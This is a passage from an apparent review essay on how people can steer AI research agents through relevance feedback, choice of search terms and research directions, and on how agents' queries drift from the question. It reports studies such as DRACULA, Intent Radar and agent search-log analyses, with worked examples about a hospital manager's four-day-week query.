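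The loop depends on finding something relevant early. When Cormack and Grossman replaced the keyword search with 1,000 random documents, most tasks needed only slightly more judgements. But for the financial forecasts, the random batch contained only two relevant documents, and the total rose from 6,000 judgements to 637,000. *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review* (Cormack and Grossman, 2015) describes a later version that can start from a short query, a description of the topic or a single relevant document. One good study of nurse resignations might therefore be enough to start the manager's agent.

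Having people do more than judge documents doesn't clearly improve the feedback loop. In a 2016 evaluation, a fully automatic method of choosing which documents to judge scored 0.71, while two methods with human help scored 0.67 and 0.51. This is weak evidence against human help, because other differences between the methods may have distorted the comparison. *Automatic and Semi-Automatic Document Selection for Technology-Assisted Review* (Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest, 2017) examines that possibility.

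The legal results show that feedback works when the need is stable and reviewers make thousands of judgements. At 30 seconds per document, the easiest of the eight tasks would take 33 hours and the hardest 150. The simulated reviewer always gave the same document the same mark, so the results can't test Cormack and Grossman's suggestion that the method can adapt to new interpretations of relevance. A manager who realises halfway through that "four-day week" has two meanings would have to correct the early marks, or those marks would keep steering the search towards the wrong meaning.

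Medical researchers use a similar loop to decide which studies belong in a systematic review, a survey meant to include all the evidence on a question. A team can face thousands of abstracts. According to *TiAb Review Plugin* (2026), ASReview, a tool for screening them, has cut the work by up to 60%.

### Two thousand judgements or a written instruction

Instead of marking documents, a person can describe to a language model what counts as relevant. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) reanalysed a test on 45,004 documents from the opioid industry, in which a commercial tool called aiR labelled each document by following a written prompt. At its more inclusive setting, aiR found 87.7% of the relevant documents, with a precision of 28.6%. A variant of continuous active learning, trained on only 2,000 judgements by junior lawyers,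 did about as well.

Cormack and Grossman present this as a success for the older method, which they developed. For somebody steering an agent, the fact that a written description matched 2,000 judgements is at least as interesting. The comparison covers a single legal matter, and the accuracy figures come from a sample with only 73 relevant documents. The firm that ran the test has not disclosed its prompt or how it developed it, so the description may have taken days to write.

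The same data show how much people disagree about relevance. The junior lawyers rejected 34% of the documents that a subject expert considered relevant, and the expert rejected 61% of those that the lawyers had accepted. One measure of agreement is the number of documents that both sides call relevant, divided by the number that at least one side calls relevant. It was 0.32 for the lawyers and the expert, but 0.36 for the expert and the classifier trained on the lawyers' marks. The classifier's agreement was slightly higher probably because some of the lawyers' errors cancelled out over 2,000 judgements. A busy manager's errors are less likely to cancel out over five marks.

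### How marks can reach a research agent

A research agent usually sends words to a search engine that doesn't accept weights, so it can't give "turnover" a weight of 1.66. A person's relevance marks can instead change the wording of the agent's queries, the order in which it reads the results, or the notes it works from.

A language model can use the marked documents to write a new query. *A Sequential Decision Framework for Evaluating LLM-Guided Search* (Huo, Parry and colleagues, 2026) describes a prompt containing the previous queries and examples of relevant and irrelevant documents. Given the manager's marks, a model might replace "four-day week productivity gains" with "nurse resignations after shorter shifts".

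*ADORE* (Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) tested a method of this kind with a language model as the judge. In each round, one model writes short passages that a relevant document might contain, and the system adds them to the original query. A judging model then grades the new results from 0 to 3. The first model receives these grades, with instructions to reinforce what the good documents have in common, cover what is missing and avoid whatever brought up the bad ones. The judge always compares documents with the original query, so a badly expanded query can't change the grading standard.

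On five standard datasets, ADORE raised the average score for the top ten results from 0.445 to 0.554, where 1 is a perfect ranking. Much of that gain came from the added text rather than the grades, since ThinkQE, an earlier method that gives the model the retrieved documents without grading them, scored 0.535. On a set of questions that need more reasoning, ADORE beat the best rival by a wider margin, 9.2%. However, an ordinary embedding-based search engine with no feedback scored 0.555 on the first five datasets, so a better search engine can improve results as much as a feedback loop.

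A judging model works only from the typed query. If the query doesn't mention nurses, the model has no basis for favoring studies of nurses, whereas the manager's marks would show that preference. A person's marks might therefore help more than ADORE's grades do, though there would be far fewer of them.

Rocchio's formula is still used, and it works on embeddings as well as term weights. *A Systematic Study of Pseudo-Relevance Feedback with LLMs* (2026) found that, in embedding-based search, the formula made better use of model-written documents than a simple average did.

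An agent can also use the marks to choose which query's results to read first. Huo and colleagues tested a rule in which the system keeps reading one list of results while the documents are relevant, and moves to the next list when one is not. A single relevant page from "nurse retention" would lead the agent to read further down those results before returning to the office trials. With all four search systems tested, combining this rule with a batch of reworded queries found more relevant documents than reading one list from the top. Some of that gain came from the reworded queries, and a language model again judged the documents.

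A reranker, a model that reorders results before the agent sees them, could use marks similarly, by moving documents like the nurse study upwards. Chen and colleagues went further and trained the search model itself on agents' behaviour. A document counted as a good result if the agent opened it and another model rated it useful. With this search model, the agent completed 78.7% of tasks on one benchmark, compared with 72.0% for an earlier model trained on agents' behaviour. On another benchmark, the figures were 49.2% and 43.7%.

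That training used 67,934 examples, far more than one person could supply. It also treats the agent's judgement as correct. In the hospital run, the agent would have judged the office trials very useful, and a search model trained on such runs could learn to return more of them. Chen and colleagues reduce this risk by including the original question in every search and keeping only runs that reached the right answer. But the manager's request for a report has no single right answer to check runs against.

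The simplest way to use marked documents is to add them to the text that the agent reads before each step. *Leveraging LLMs for Title and Abstract Screening for Systematic Review* (2025) describes this method for screening. The prompt contains several titles and abstracts labelled "include" or "exclude", and the model follows their example. For a research agent, the main advantage is that the marks can influence every later query. The manager could mark five documents once and the agent could apply those marks throughout the run, whereas judging 15 results for each of 80 queries would take 1,200 judgements.

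The agent still has to turn these notes into a good query. Chen and colleagues found that adding opened documents, or the agent's comments on them, directly to the search input lowered recall. The search will probably work better if the agent reads the notes and writes the query itself than if the software pastes the notes into the search.

Not every model uses feedback well. *Multi-Turn Agentic Scientific Literature Search via Workflow Induction* (2026) tested agents that find papers by combining steps such as keyword search, citation tracing and filtering. A simulated user gave feedback by answering clarifying questions rather than by marking documents. With GPT-5.4, feedback raised the share of tasks with a correct paper in the top five from 79.5% to 84.0%. With the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B, the share fell from 69.0% to 58.0%, partly because the model made more errors when it revised its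 steps. Training the small model to build and revise these steps raised the share to 77.0%.

Some products also keep marks for later use. *WisPaper* (2025) describes a paper-search tool that adds users' likes and dislikes of papers to a profile of their interests. *FLAIR* (2025) describes a Microsoft Copilot assistant that uses past feedback to choose documents when someone asks the same or a similar question. Neither approach helps much with a first question on a new subject, such as the manager's.

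Language models judged the documents in the ADORE, ITER and Huo experiments, so the results don't show how much a few marks from a person would help a research agent. That would depend partly on whether people mark documents at all, which searchers rarely do, and on whether the agent can tell what a mark means. When the manager rejects an office trial, the reason could be the office setting, the focus on productivity, the country or the age of the study. Rocchio's formula lowers the weight of every term in the rejected document, and a language model has to guess the reason. If the manager adds "wrong kind of workplace", the agent can drop the office trials but keep a hospital study that measures productivity.

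## Choosing search terms and research directions

The manager can give feedback on a search term, for example by striking "productivity" off a list. The manager can also pick one direction, meaning a sub-question that the agent may pursue next, over another, such as "why ward nurses resign" over "results from office trials". Both kinds of feedback leave the agent with much less to guess than when the manager rejects a whole document.

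There are fewer search terms and research directions than documents. A run may open dozens of pages but investigate only five or six sub-questions. The manager can judge those before anyone has read anything, and can see from them what the agent is about to do. If the request was about hospitals and no direction on the list mentions them, the agent has clearly misread it. A first page of results about office trials is more ambiguous, because it could come from a weak search.

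The manager doesn't have to invent the terms either. Kangasrääsiö, Głowacka and Kaski (2016) point out in *Interactive Intent Modeling* that people find it easier to recognise a relevant search feature than to generate one. The manager might never type "intention to leave", a common research term for thinking about quitting a job, but would probably recognise it on a list.

The drawback is that people judge a search term by what it seems to mean rather than by what it retrieves. "Four-day week" looks right on any list, but it retrieves studies of both kinds of four-day week.

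### Hidden, visible and editable terms

Relevance feedback usually adds terms to the query without telling the searcher. In the mid-1990s, Jürgen Koenemann and Nicholas Belkin tested whether people search better when they can see or change those terms. *Supporting Interactive Information Retrieval Through Relevance Feedback* (Koenemann, 1996) reports that 64 complete novices searched 75,000 *Wall Street Journal* articles. Each did one 20-minute task on a baseline system without feedback and another on one of the feedback versions, except for a baseline group that had no feedback in either task.

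The textbook *Modern Information Retrieval* (Baeza-Yates and Ribeiro-Neto, 1999) gives the average number of search rounds per group:

| Version | What the searcher could do | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | Rewrite the query by hand | 8.2 |
| Hidden terms | Mark documents as relevant, after which the system added terms silently | 7.7 |
| Visible terms | Mark documents and see which terms the system had added | 8.8 |
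| Editable terms | Mark documents and edit the list of terms | 5.8 |

The people who could edit the terms reached significantly higher precision than those without feedback, and the other two groups fell in between. Editing the terms reduced the number of rounds, but seeing them without being able to change them did not. Search times were similar in all four groups, probably because the people who edited spent the time they saved reading the lists of terms.

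People in this experiment still marked documents when they could edit terms, averaging 11 to 14 documents in each of the three feedback versions. Several said they preferred the "lazy" approach of picking suggested terms to thinking up their own. This suggests keeping the suggested terms and dropping the marking.

Belkin's group later tried this with a system that assumed the top-ranked documents were relevant and took its suggestions from them, a method called pseudo-relevance feedback. *Interface Techniques for Making Searching for Information More Effective* reports that people accepted this version better than one that asked for judgements first, were more satisfied with the results and performed better. The method would have suited the manager less well, because the top-ranked documents were office trials and would have produced more office terms.

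The same group also experimented with terms to avoid. Rocchio's formula mostly uses rejected documents to trim weights. Belkin and colleagues (2001), in *Iterative exploration, design and evaluation of support for query reformulation*, argue that a term found only in rejected documents is a useful sign of the wrong context or point of view. Their system suggested such terms so the searcher could give them negative weights. The manager could then lower the ranking of documents containing "headquarters" or "software firm" without penalizing "four-day week". But in one of the four yearly studies, people used the suggestions less than the researchers had expected and did not find them very useful for the task.

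Studies of asking people for feedback on search terms have had mixed results. Kelly and Fu (2006), in *Elicitation of Term Relevance Feedback*, tested three ways of collecting this feedback with 61 people, and all three produced significantly better queries than the baseline. They describe earlier research as inconclusive. *Modern Information Retrieval* mentions a library catalogue in which choosing terms was not successful overall. The catalogue's designers blamed the interface, but people had also often marked only one document before asking for terms, so the system had little information for suggesting them.

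### A map of keywords

Ruotsalo, Peltonen and colleagues (2013), in *Directing Exploratory Search with Interactive Intent Modeling*, built a search tool around keywords. They call its display the Intent Radar:

1. The searcher types a query, such as "machine vision". The system takes keywords from the top-ranked documents and estimates how relevant each one is.
2. It puts the most relevant keywords in an inner circle, with the best nearest the centre. Keywords on similar subjects lie in similar directions.
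3. An outer ring previews where each choice would lead. For every inner keyword, the system works out what it would show next if the searcher gave that keyword full marks.
4. The searcher drags keywords towards the centre to get more of them, or off the radar to reject them.
5. Within three seconds, the system updates its estimates and retrieves new documents.

Each drag gives a keyword a rating *r* between 0 and 1. The system describes every keyword by a vector **k**, which records the documents that contain it, and fits weights **w** so that **k** · **w** matches the ratings so far. It uses these weights to estimate the relevance of keywords the searcher hasn't touched. If the manager drags "nurse retention" to the centre, the estimated relevance of "burnout" will rise too if the two keywords occur in the same papers.

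The system doesn't simply show the keywords with the highest estimates. It ranks them by

estimated relevance + α × uncertainty

where α sets how adventurous the display is. Suppose α is 1. A keyword with an estimate of 0.5 and an uncertainty of 0.3 scores 0.8, which puts it ahead of a safer keyword with 0.7 and 0.05. The uncertain keyword may be useless, but it gives the person a chance to reveal an interest that the system would otherwise have missed.

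Thirty graduate students tested the tool on a database of over 50 million scientific documents. Each had 30 minutes to find references and outline an essay on either robotics or semantic search. Ten used the radar, ten used a simpler list of about ten keywords, and ten could only type queries. Experts who did not know which system a student had used graded the outlines. The fullest results are in Ruotsalo, Peltonen and colleagues (2018), in *Interactive Intent Modeling for Exploratory Search*:

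| Average per person | Typed queries | Keyword list | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert grade, 0 to 5 | 1.88 | 1.87 | 2.79 |
| Recall of less obvious relevant documents | 3% | 8% | 9% |
| Precision, all relevant documents | 71% | 79% | 65% |
| Actions in the session | 8.7 | 21.2 | 38.9 |
| Typed queries among those actions | 8.7 | 7.1 | 7.8 |
| Seconds between actions | 113 | 59 | 62 |
| Convinced they found the right articles, 1 to 5 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 2.6 |

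Both keyword systems helped people move beyond the well-known overview articles. The differences in precision were not statistically significant. People still typed about as many queries as before, then used the keywords to adjust the search.

Some of the gain in recall comes from the number of documents people saw. The averages imply that radar users saw roughly 600 and typed-query users about 250, and a person who sees more documents will usually see more relevant ones. The expert grades don't have this problem. List users found nearly as many of the less obvious documents as radar users, yet their outlines were no better than those of people who only typed, so apparently the radar's overview of the subject improved the outlines. The robotics task may have favoured the radar, because it asked for sub-fields, application areas and algorithms, which is close to what a map of keywords displays.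 In a second experiment, 24 people had two minutes to pick out the main topics in a set of results, and the map again improved their coverage.

Radar users did the best work but were also the least sure that they had found the right articles. Ruotsalo and colleagues suggest that the map made users aware of directions they hadn't had time to explore. Such doubt is useful to somebody supervising a research agent.

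Thirty-one keyword adjustments in half an hour is too much to ask of someone who has handed the job to an agent. The preview in the outer ring is easier to adapt. An agent could show the first query it would send for each direction, so that the person sees what each choice leads to before choosing.

### What researchers chose and rejected

A direction gives a research agent more to work with than a term. The agent writes its own queries, and one extra word may influence only a few of them, while a sub-question can shape a whole branch of the run. Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *DRACULA*, collected the largest set of human choices of this kind. Nineteen computer science researchers worked for five weeks, about 450 paid hours in total, on 902 different questions. For each question:

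1. The researcher picked a question of interest from those that earlier users had put to a scientific search tool.
2. A language model proposed eight actions, such as "Add a section on datasets". Four came from the question alone, and the other four also drew on papers that the researcher had chosen to represent their interests. Each set of four had one action on content, one on style, one on how broadly to read the question and one on research ideas.
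3. The researcher ticked the actions they wanted and gave reasons.
4. An agent called MyScholarQA wrote a report that followed the ticked actions.
5. The researcher judged whether the agent had carried out each one well.

Ticked actions can change what the agent looks for, because MyScholarQA uses them when it turns the question into search terms. It also uses them for the outline and the writing.

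The study produced 8,103 choices about proposed actions and 5,230 judgements of execution. People judged execution only for the actions they had ticked, so they wanted roughly 65% of what the models proposed. A larger share of the ticked actions received a good mark for execution. Balepur and colleagues conclude that agents are better at carrying out a chosen action than at proposing one that people want. The two rates measure different things, since someone may decline a sensible suggestion just to keep the report short. But people gave the system's limitations as the reason for only 19 rejections, so doubts about execution do not explain why the first rate was lower.

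The proposals that people liked best had little to do with searching:

| Kind of action | Times proposed | Share chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise the key points | 332 | 79.8% |
| Compare methods or systems | 461 | 77.4% |
| Narrow the scope or exclude content | 772 | 66.2% |
| Refine the literature search | 629 | 60.4% |
| Shift the thematic focus | 765 | 59.7% |
| Add tools and resources | 128 | 58.6% |
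| Connect to other fields | 105 | 48.6% |

A summary requires nothing from the reader and suits almost any question. People turned down about 40% of proposals to change focus or run a different literature search, the kinds of action that would rescue the hospital report. Models are less accurate at predicting the directions that matter most for steering.

Balepur and colleagues used a language model to sort 2,384 explanations for rejected actions. In the largest group, with 394 explanations, people said that the action narrowed the scope too much. In another 257, they said that it went beyond what they needed. These two groups make up 27% of the explanations. The share rises to 53% with the 319 about actions that people found irrelevant to the topic and the 293 about actions that had the right topic but the wrong aspect of it. One researcher rejected a proposal to benchmark methods on video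 datasets with the words "No need for benchmarks, I want to see how to implement it", a purpose that the agent could not have known from the question alone.

People complained about both narrow and broad proposals, so an agent has to offer both kinds instead of always favoring one.

### Learning from a person's past choices

If an agent could predict which directions a person would choose, it could show a shorter list or skip the list. Balepur and colleagues asked GPT-5 to predict each choice in the last tenth of their data. They scored it by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for chosen and rejected actions, so a model can't do well by always predicting "chosen". The standard error is about 0.02.

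| What GPT-5 had to go on | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random guesses) | 0.497 |
| 1,000 past choices by all the researchers | 0.614 |
| The person's own past choices | 0.683 |
| The same number of choices, drawn from everyone | 0.600 |
| How often each person ticks an action | 0.592 |
| The person's own choices plus papers they picked | 0.582 |
| Five rules the person wrote about their preferences | 0.603 |
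| Five rules GPT-5 inferred from the person's choices | 0.631 |

A person's own choices helped most, and all five models in the study predicted better with them than with everyone's choices. The rules people wrote about themselves helped no more than other people's choices. These rules described an ideal research tool in general terms, such as "Introductions must follow academic paper structures", which doesn't indicate whether a particular question calls for benchmarks.

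An agent may not need a long history of a researcher's choices. The data included about 300 past choices per researcher. When GPT-5 first selected the ten most relevant ones, it scored 0.685, as well as it did with all of them. It scored 0.631 with ten random choices. With fifty relevant ones it scored 0.664, so the ten-choice result may be partly luck.

The predictions are still poor. Even when given the person's own history, GPT-5 was right about 72% of the time. Always predicting "chosen" would have been right 68% of the time, because that was the share of chosen actions in the test data. An agent that relied on these predictions would often drop a direction the person wanted.

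A better model might not close the whole gap. Five months later, 18 of the researchers chose again for four of their old questions. Their new choices predicted their old ones with a score of only 0.672, compared with GPT-5's 0.664 on the same questions. One person had first wanted an action that explained hallucinations in a new way, but now rejected it because they were "interested in solutions, not new insights". Another had first chosen a definition of fall detection for an audience, but no longer wanted it now that they were reading the report alone.

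The 0.672 is not a firm ceiling, because five months is a long time and some of the first choices were lukewarm. For 365 chosen actions, the stated reason amounted to little more than "it's fine". People also differed widely in consistency. One person's old and new choices matched with a score of 0.945 and another's with 0.434. GPT-5 did relatively badly on the consistent people, so a better model could still improve there, but the agent has to ask the inconsistent ones.

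Past behaviour also revealed only some of users' preferences in a test on web tasks. *AdaptArena* (2026) reconstructed the preferences of ten simulated users from records of their earlier tasks, and the resulting profiles covered 51.67% of the true preferences on average. The users' preferences were fixed by design, which should have made them easier to reconstruct.

### Using past choices to propose better directions

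Balepur and colleagues next used the histories to write proposals. Eighteen researchers each wrote ten new questions of their own. For every question, GPT-4.1 proposed four actions from each of four sources:

| Source of the proposals | Share chosen | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The person's past choices | 0.857 | 0.830–0.884 |
| The question alone | 0.817 | 0.787–0.847 |
| Rules the person wrote | 0.741 | 0.707–0.775 |
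| Research papers | 0.682 | 0.646–0.718 |

Proposals based on the person's past choices came first, but only four points ahead of proposals that used no personal information, and the two intervals overlap. Variety is a stronger reason to use past choices. Only 12.1% of the proposals based on them overlapped with the generic ones, so the person got extra options that they mostly wanted.

Papers did worst, probably because they show what somebody works on, not what they want to know today. The team had already seen this problem in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026), the study that introduced MyScholarQA. In 90-minute interviews, 21 people used the agent and found 73% of its profiles, actions and reports satisfactory, but a recurring fault was that personalised actions drifted away from the question. In tests with simulated users, a language model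 judged that 16% to 28% of personalised actions contradicted the question, depending on which model wrote them, compared with 7% to 11% of generic ones. An agent should not give a hospital manager trials run in offices just because the manager once researched office leases.

High selection rates can also make a list of proposed actions seem more useful than it is. In the same tests, an agent that saw only the question already carried out 45% to 57% of the generic actions and 28% to 39% of the personalised ones, so selecting those actions would not have steered it. In the follow-up study, people selected about 77% of the proposals, or 12 out of 16. Someone who selects nearly everything on a list tells the agent little about what matters most. These rates also don't show that the chosen actions led to better reports.

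### A short list for the manager

These results favour a short list whose items differ in scope, including at least one that is wider than the request and one that is narrower. The agent might offer the manager this:

| Direction | How it differs | First query |
|---|---|---|
| Resignations among ward nurses on shorter hours at the same pay | Narrower than the request | "reduced hours nurse retention" |
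| Turnover among all hospital staff under any four-day week | As typed | "four-day week hospital turnover" |
| Turnover in other round-the-clock work, such as care homes | Wider | "shorter shifts care home turnover" |
| How hospitals cover nights after cutting hours | Different purpose | "nurse rostering reduced hours" |

Four variations on "effects of a four-day week" would take as long to read as four distinct directions and reveal much less. The manager should also be able to add or edit a direction, in case none of the four fits. Balepur and colleagues let people tick as many actions as they liked. Limiting the manager to two would make them prioritize, but it could exclude a direction that later proves important.

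Reading four lines might take half a minute. The 450 hours in the DRACULA study can't be used to check this estimate, because they included writing reasons for every choice and reading whole reports. The participants were paid computer scientists who, in the main study, worked on other people's questions. A manager with a real decision to make may choose more carefully, or may not bother to choose.

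The agent can save the manager's picks for next time, but it should also save what each pick was for. Suppose the manager picks the first direction while deciding whether to try a four-day week. Two months later the hospital has approved a trial, and the manager asks about four-day weeks again. The saved pick would lead the agent to studies of resignations, but the manager now needs rosters. The agent is unlikely to notice the change from its records because the topic and the person are the same. It should show the list again, or at least ask what the new report is for.

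## Recognising that a search has left the question

An agent may not keep to the direction its manager picked. Its successive queries may move away from what the manager originally wanted to know, which search researchers call query drift. The manager has to spot this drift from outside the search.

### How the top results pull a query away

Drift is easiest to see in pseudo-relevance feedback, which uses Rocchio's formula but treats the top-ranked documents as relevant instead of relying on the person's marks. It usually omits the subtraction, because nobody has rejected any documents.

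The manager's query is again (1, 1, 1, 0), with the terms in the order four-day week, hospital, turnover and productivity. Suppose the collection holds office trials and studies of why nurses resign, but nothing on four-day weeks in hospitals. The nurse studies contain only "hospital" from the query and score 0.8. The office trials score 1.0, so they fill the top of the list. Their mean vector is (0.9, 0, 0.1, 0.9), and the software adds 0.75 times that to the query. The next search ranks the same office trials at the top, so the software adds the same amount again.

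| Round | Four-day week | Hospital | Turnover | Productivity | Office trial scores | Nurse study scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 1.675 | 1 | 1.075 | 0.675 | 2.22 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 2.35 | 1 | 1.15 | 1.35 | 3.45 | 0.80 |

After two rounds, "productivity", which the manager never typed, outweighs both "hospital" and "turnover". The software has deleted nothing, and "hospital" still has its original weight of 1, but its share of the total weight has fallen from a third to about a sixth.

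The drifted query would also be worse at ranking better documents added later. Suppose somebody adds a hospital study that uses all three of the manager's terms, with weights (0.8, 0.6, 0.9, 0.1). With the original query, the study would score 2.3 and the office trials 1.0. After two rounds, the study would lead by only 3.65 to 3.45, and after a third it would fall behind, 4.33 to 4.67.

People use the method because it helps more often than not. It amplifies whatever the first search found, so if the first results had been hospital studies, the same arithmetic would have added "nurse" without any effort from the manager.

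### Choosing better documents or safer terms

Mitra, Singhal and Buckley (1998), in *Improving Automatic Query Expansion*, tried to prevent drift by reranking the top results before choosing which ones to use to expand the query. They gave a document less credit for matching a second query word that tends to appear with the first, so a document that matched several separate parts of the query could overtake one that matched a single part several times. This often prevented drift, but reranking can only promote documents that the first search returned, so it cannot help if they are all office trials.

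A later remedy controls the added terms instead. Collins-Thompson (2009), in *Reducing the Risk of Query Expansion via Robust Constrained Optimization*, started from the observation that good averages hide bad failures. Ordinary expansion raised average precision on all six test collections, yet on one of them it made slightly more queries worse than better. The remedy takes the terms that ordinary expansion proposes and chooses new weights to maximise

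expected benefit − κ × uncertainty

where κ sets how cautious the system is. Two further rules keep the original query terms close to full weight and stop the added words from clustering around one part of the query. For the manager, the second rule would limit how many office words could come in through "four-day week" while "hospital" and "turnover" brought in none.

The keyword map in the previous section also had an uncertainty term, but it added uncertainty instead of subtracting it. Adding it makes sense when a person is there to reject bad suggestions, but is risky when nobody is checking them.

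Collins-Thompson counted the relevant documents that dropped out of the top 20 on queries that expansion had harmed. The remedy cut these losses by 21% to 77%, depending on the collection, without lowering average precision. In the best case, the count fell from 117 to 27. Giving the original terms a heavy weight mostly improved average precision and did little to reduce the risk of failure. The treatment of uncertainty reduced that risk more. The hospital example suggests why, since the query drifted even though "hospital" kept its full weight throughout.

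### The housing-fund question

A language-model agent writes its queries in ordinary words, so no weights creep upwards, but it can still end up somewhere else. Lin, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Fishing for Answers*, built an agent that answers questions from over 40,000 government documents, and they give this example of drift:

1. A user who left a company three years ago asks whether they can still recover their housing fund contributions. (A housing fund is a savings scheme that employers and employees both pay into.)
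2. The agent searches for "housing fund withdrawal time limit regulations".
3. It then searches for "housing fund withdrawal conditions for resigned employees".

Lin and colleagues interpret the user's question as asking how to reclaim contributions from a former employer. The agent instead searched for how people withdraw money from their accounts. The withdrawal rules concern housing funds, and some apply to people who have resigned, so the results would have seemed relevant to anyone who had forgotten the exact question.

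The agent changed the question in its first rewording, before any documents had come back, so bad results can't have caused the change. They probably made it harder to notice, though. The last query looks like an improvement because it restores the detail that the user has left the company. The agent's reading is understandable, since "recover" can have either meaning, but a clarifying question would have settled which one the user intended.

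Lin and colleagues tested the agent on 1,000 questions at four levels of difficulty. On the two easier levels it scored 86.5 and 86.0 out of 100, slightly below the 89.5 and 88.5 of a system that searched once with the user's own question. On the two harder levels it scored 5 and 10.5 points higher than that system. The researchers attribute the agent's lower scores on easy questions to drift, because the user's wording was already good and rewriting it could only make it worse.

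Their remedy is to have the system send the user's original question alongside the agent's version on the first search. Scores rose by 3.5 points on both easier levels, and by 3.0 and 2.0 on the harder ones. Some of the gain may come from the agent seeing more passages, since the comparison didn't hold the number of passages constant.

Before AI research agents existed, Zighelnic and Kurland (2008), in *Query-drift prevention for robust query expansion*, merged the results of the original query with those of the expanded one. The merged list was significantly better than the original query's results and more reliable than the expanded query's. Chen and colleagues included the main question in every search, which raised the share of completed tasks from 72.0% to 78.0% on one benchmark but made little difference on a harder one (45.3% to 44.2%).

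Repeating the question would have kept "hospitals" in the manager's searches, but it could not have put "nurses" there.

An agent that has drifted from the question may also stop searching too early to return to it. Lin and colleagues padded the first results with irrelevant passages while keeping the answer incomplete. The agent searched again 95% of the time when the results contained 3,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but only 25% of the time when they contained 12,000. An agent that has retrieved many office trials might therefore be less likely to search for hospital trials.

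### What search logs show

Learning how agents usually behave requires more than examples. In *Agentic Search in the Wild*, Ning, Long and colleagues (2026) analysed 14.44 million requests that agents sent between June and December 2025 to DeepResearchGym, a search service for research on agents. They grouped requests that were close in meaning and time into 3.97 million sessions. Nearly half of the sessions contained a single query, so only the others show how queries change.

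In these sessions, the next query came within ten seconds in 56% of cases and within a minute in 89%. A manager who stops to read one page of results will be several queries behind when they finish.

On average, 54% of the new words in a query had already appeared in text that the service returned earlier in the session. This average counts steps with no new words as zero, and about a third of steps were near-repeats. Without the near-repeats, the average is about 70%. So agents seem to run something like the pseudo-relevance loop, in which results supply words for the next search without a person having judged those results. The evidence is circumstantial, because a long page contains many words that an agent might have used anyway, and the logs don't record what the agent read.

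A language model sorted a sample of the steps into four kinds:

| Change from the previous query | Share of steps | New words found in earlier results | Overlap between the two lists of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower | 22% | 78% | 23% |
| Broader | 9% | 53% | 23% |
| Another aspect of the topic | 37% | 70% | 7% |
| Near-repeat | 32% | 21% | 78% |

Agents rarely broaden a search. They do it less than any other search move, and nearly half the time they narrow the search again straight away. This is worrying for the hospital run, because an agent that has narrowed its search to office trials needs to broaden it.

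*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in chats donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. Most of the words in the first queries came from the conversation, and more of the words in later queries came from search results. Queries also became more specific, with more dates, places and names.

Successive searches return fewer new results. In the runs that Chen and colleagues analysed, on average 7.6 of the ten results were new in the second search and 6.6 in the third. Consecutive queries stayed close, with an average similarity of 0.66, compared with 0.24 for queries from different runs.

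Agents also repeat themselves more as a session goes on. In Ning and colleagues' fact-seeking sessions, near-repeats made up 43% of steps by the ninth step. In *A Picture of Agentic Search*, Pezzuti, Frieder and colleagues (2026) recorded small open models, with 3 to 7 billion parameters, alternating between substantially rewording a query and returning to an earlier one. One run reached 186 searches, whereas people tend to give up after two or three rewordings. Better ranking of the results hardly changed the pattern, so the cause is probably the models rather than the search engine. Current commercial agents may repeat themselves less often than these small models.

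None of this measures drift directly. Ning and colleagues' logs don't record the user's request or whether the answer was good, so they can't be used to tell which sessions drifted from the question and which found what the user needed.

### Refinement or drift

A good agent should change its queries and learn words from what it reads. "Nurse retention", for example, is a better search term than anything the manager typed. But refining a search and drifting from the question produce many of the same traces.

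Suppose the agent begins with "four-day week hospital turnover" and then sends one of these:

| Next query | Manager's terms it keeps | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| "nurse retention reduced hours" | None | Refinement, since it asks the manager's question in researchers' language |
| "four-day week definition" | Four-day week | A detour, which is fine if the agent returns |
| "four-day week turnover care homes" | Four-day week, turnover | A wider comparison, useful if the report presents it as one |
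| "four-day week hospital productivity" | Four-day week, hospital | Drift, because the outcome has changed |
| "four-day week productivity gains" | Four-day week | Drift, because hospitals have gone as well |

The best of the five searches uses none of the manager's three terms, while one of the worst uses two, so ranking them by shared words would almost reverse their order of quality.

Distance in meaning has a similar weakness. Ning and colleagues compared the first and last queries of each session on a scale where 0 means the two point the same way. The average gap was 0.21 for fact-seeking sessions and 0.28 for sessions that called for analysis. Analytical questions have more parts, so an agent ought to move further from its first query when working on them. Specificity doesn't reliably show that a search is still on the question either. Amani and colleagues take growing specificity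 as a sign that agents are reducing ambiguity, which is often true, but a query such as "four-day week productivity UK software firms" can be very specific and still have left the question.

A more useful test is to imagine that the search succeeds completely and ask which part of the question the results would answer. With perfect results for "nurse retention reduced hours", the manager would learn whether nurses stay, but even perfect results for "four-day week productivity gains" would include nothing about anyone leaving.

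The test works better on a group of queries than on one, because any single query may be for background, and a detour becomes drift only when the agent fails to come back. The test also needs a reader who knows the question well. In the housing-fund case, the reader has to see that withdrawing money differs from reclaiming contributions, a distinction the agent had already missed.

### When the searches look generic but the advice does not

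One might expect an agent's searches to reflect the circumstances of the person it is working for. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Happens During Autonomous Deep Research After the User Steps Away?*, using a method called DRaligned. They gave agents pairs of requests that were identical except for one fact about the user. In one pair, a student from Suzhou wants to backpack around Southeast Asia for two weeks, and the last line says the student is male in one request and female in the other. The agents then worked without further human input.

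The main study covered 24 tasks, five families of models and 110 pairs of requests. The measurement went as follows:

1. A language model read each search request and each final report without knowing which user it was for. It judged whether the text suited the first version of the user, the second, both or neither.
2. It did this twice, with the two versions in opposite order. A report's label counted only if both readings agreed.
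3. A text that suited only the first version scored 1, one that suited only the second scored −1, and the others scored 0. For searches, the researchers averaged the scores of all the requests in a run.
4. The contrast for a pair is

contrast = (score in the first user's run − score in the second user's run) / 2

A contrast of 1 means each run clearly suited its own user, and 0 means the fact made no measurable difference. The average contrast was 0.15 for search requests (95% interval 0.08 to 0.24) and 0.83 for the final advice (95% interval 0.72 to 0.92). Among the pairs whose searches showed no contrast, 28 had readable final reports, and 27 of those differed in the expected direction.

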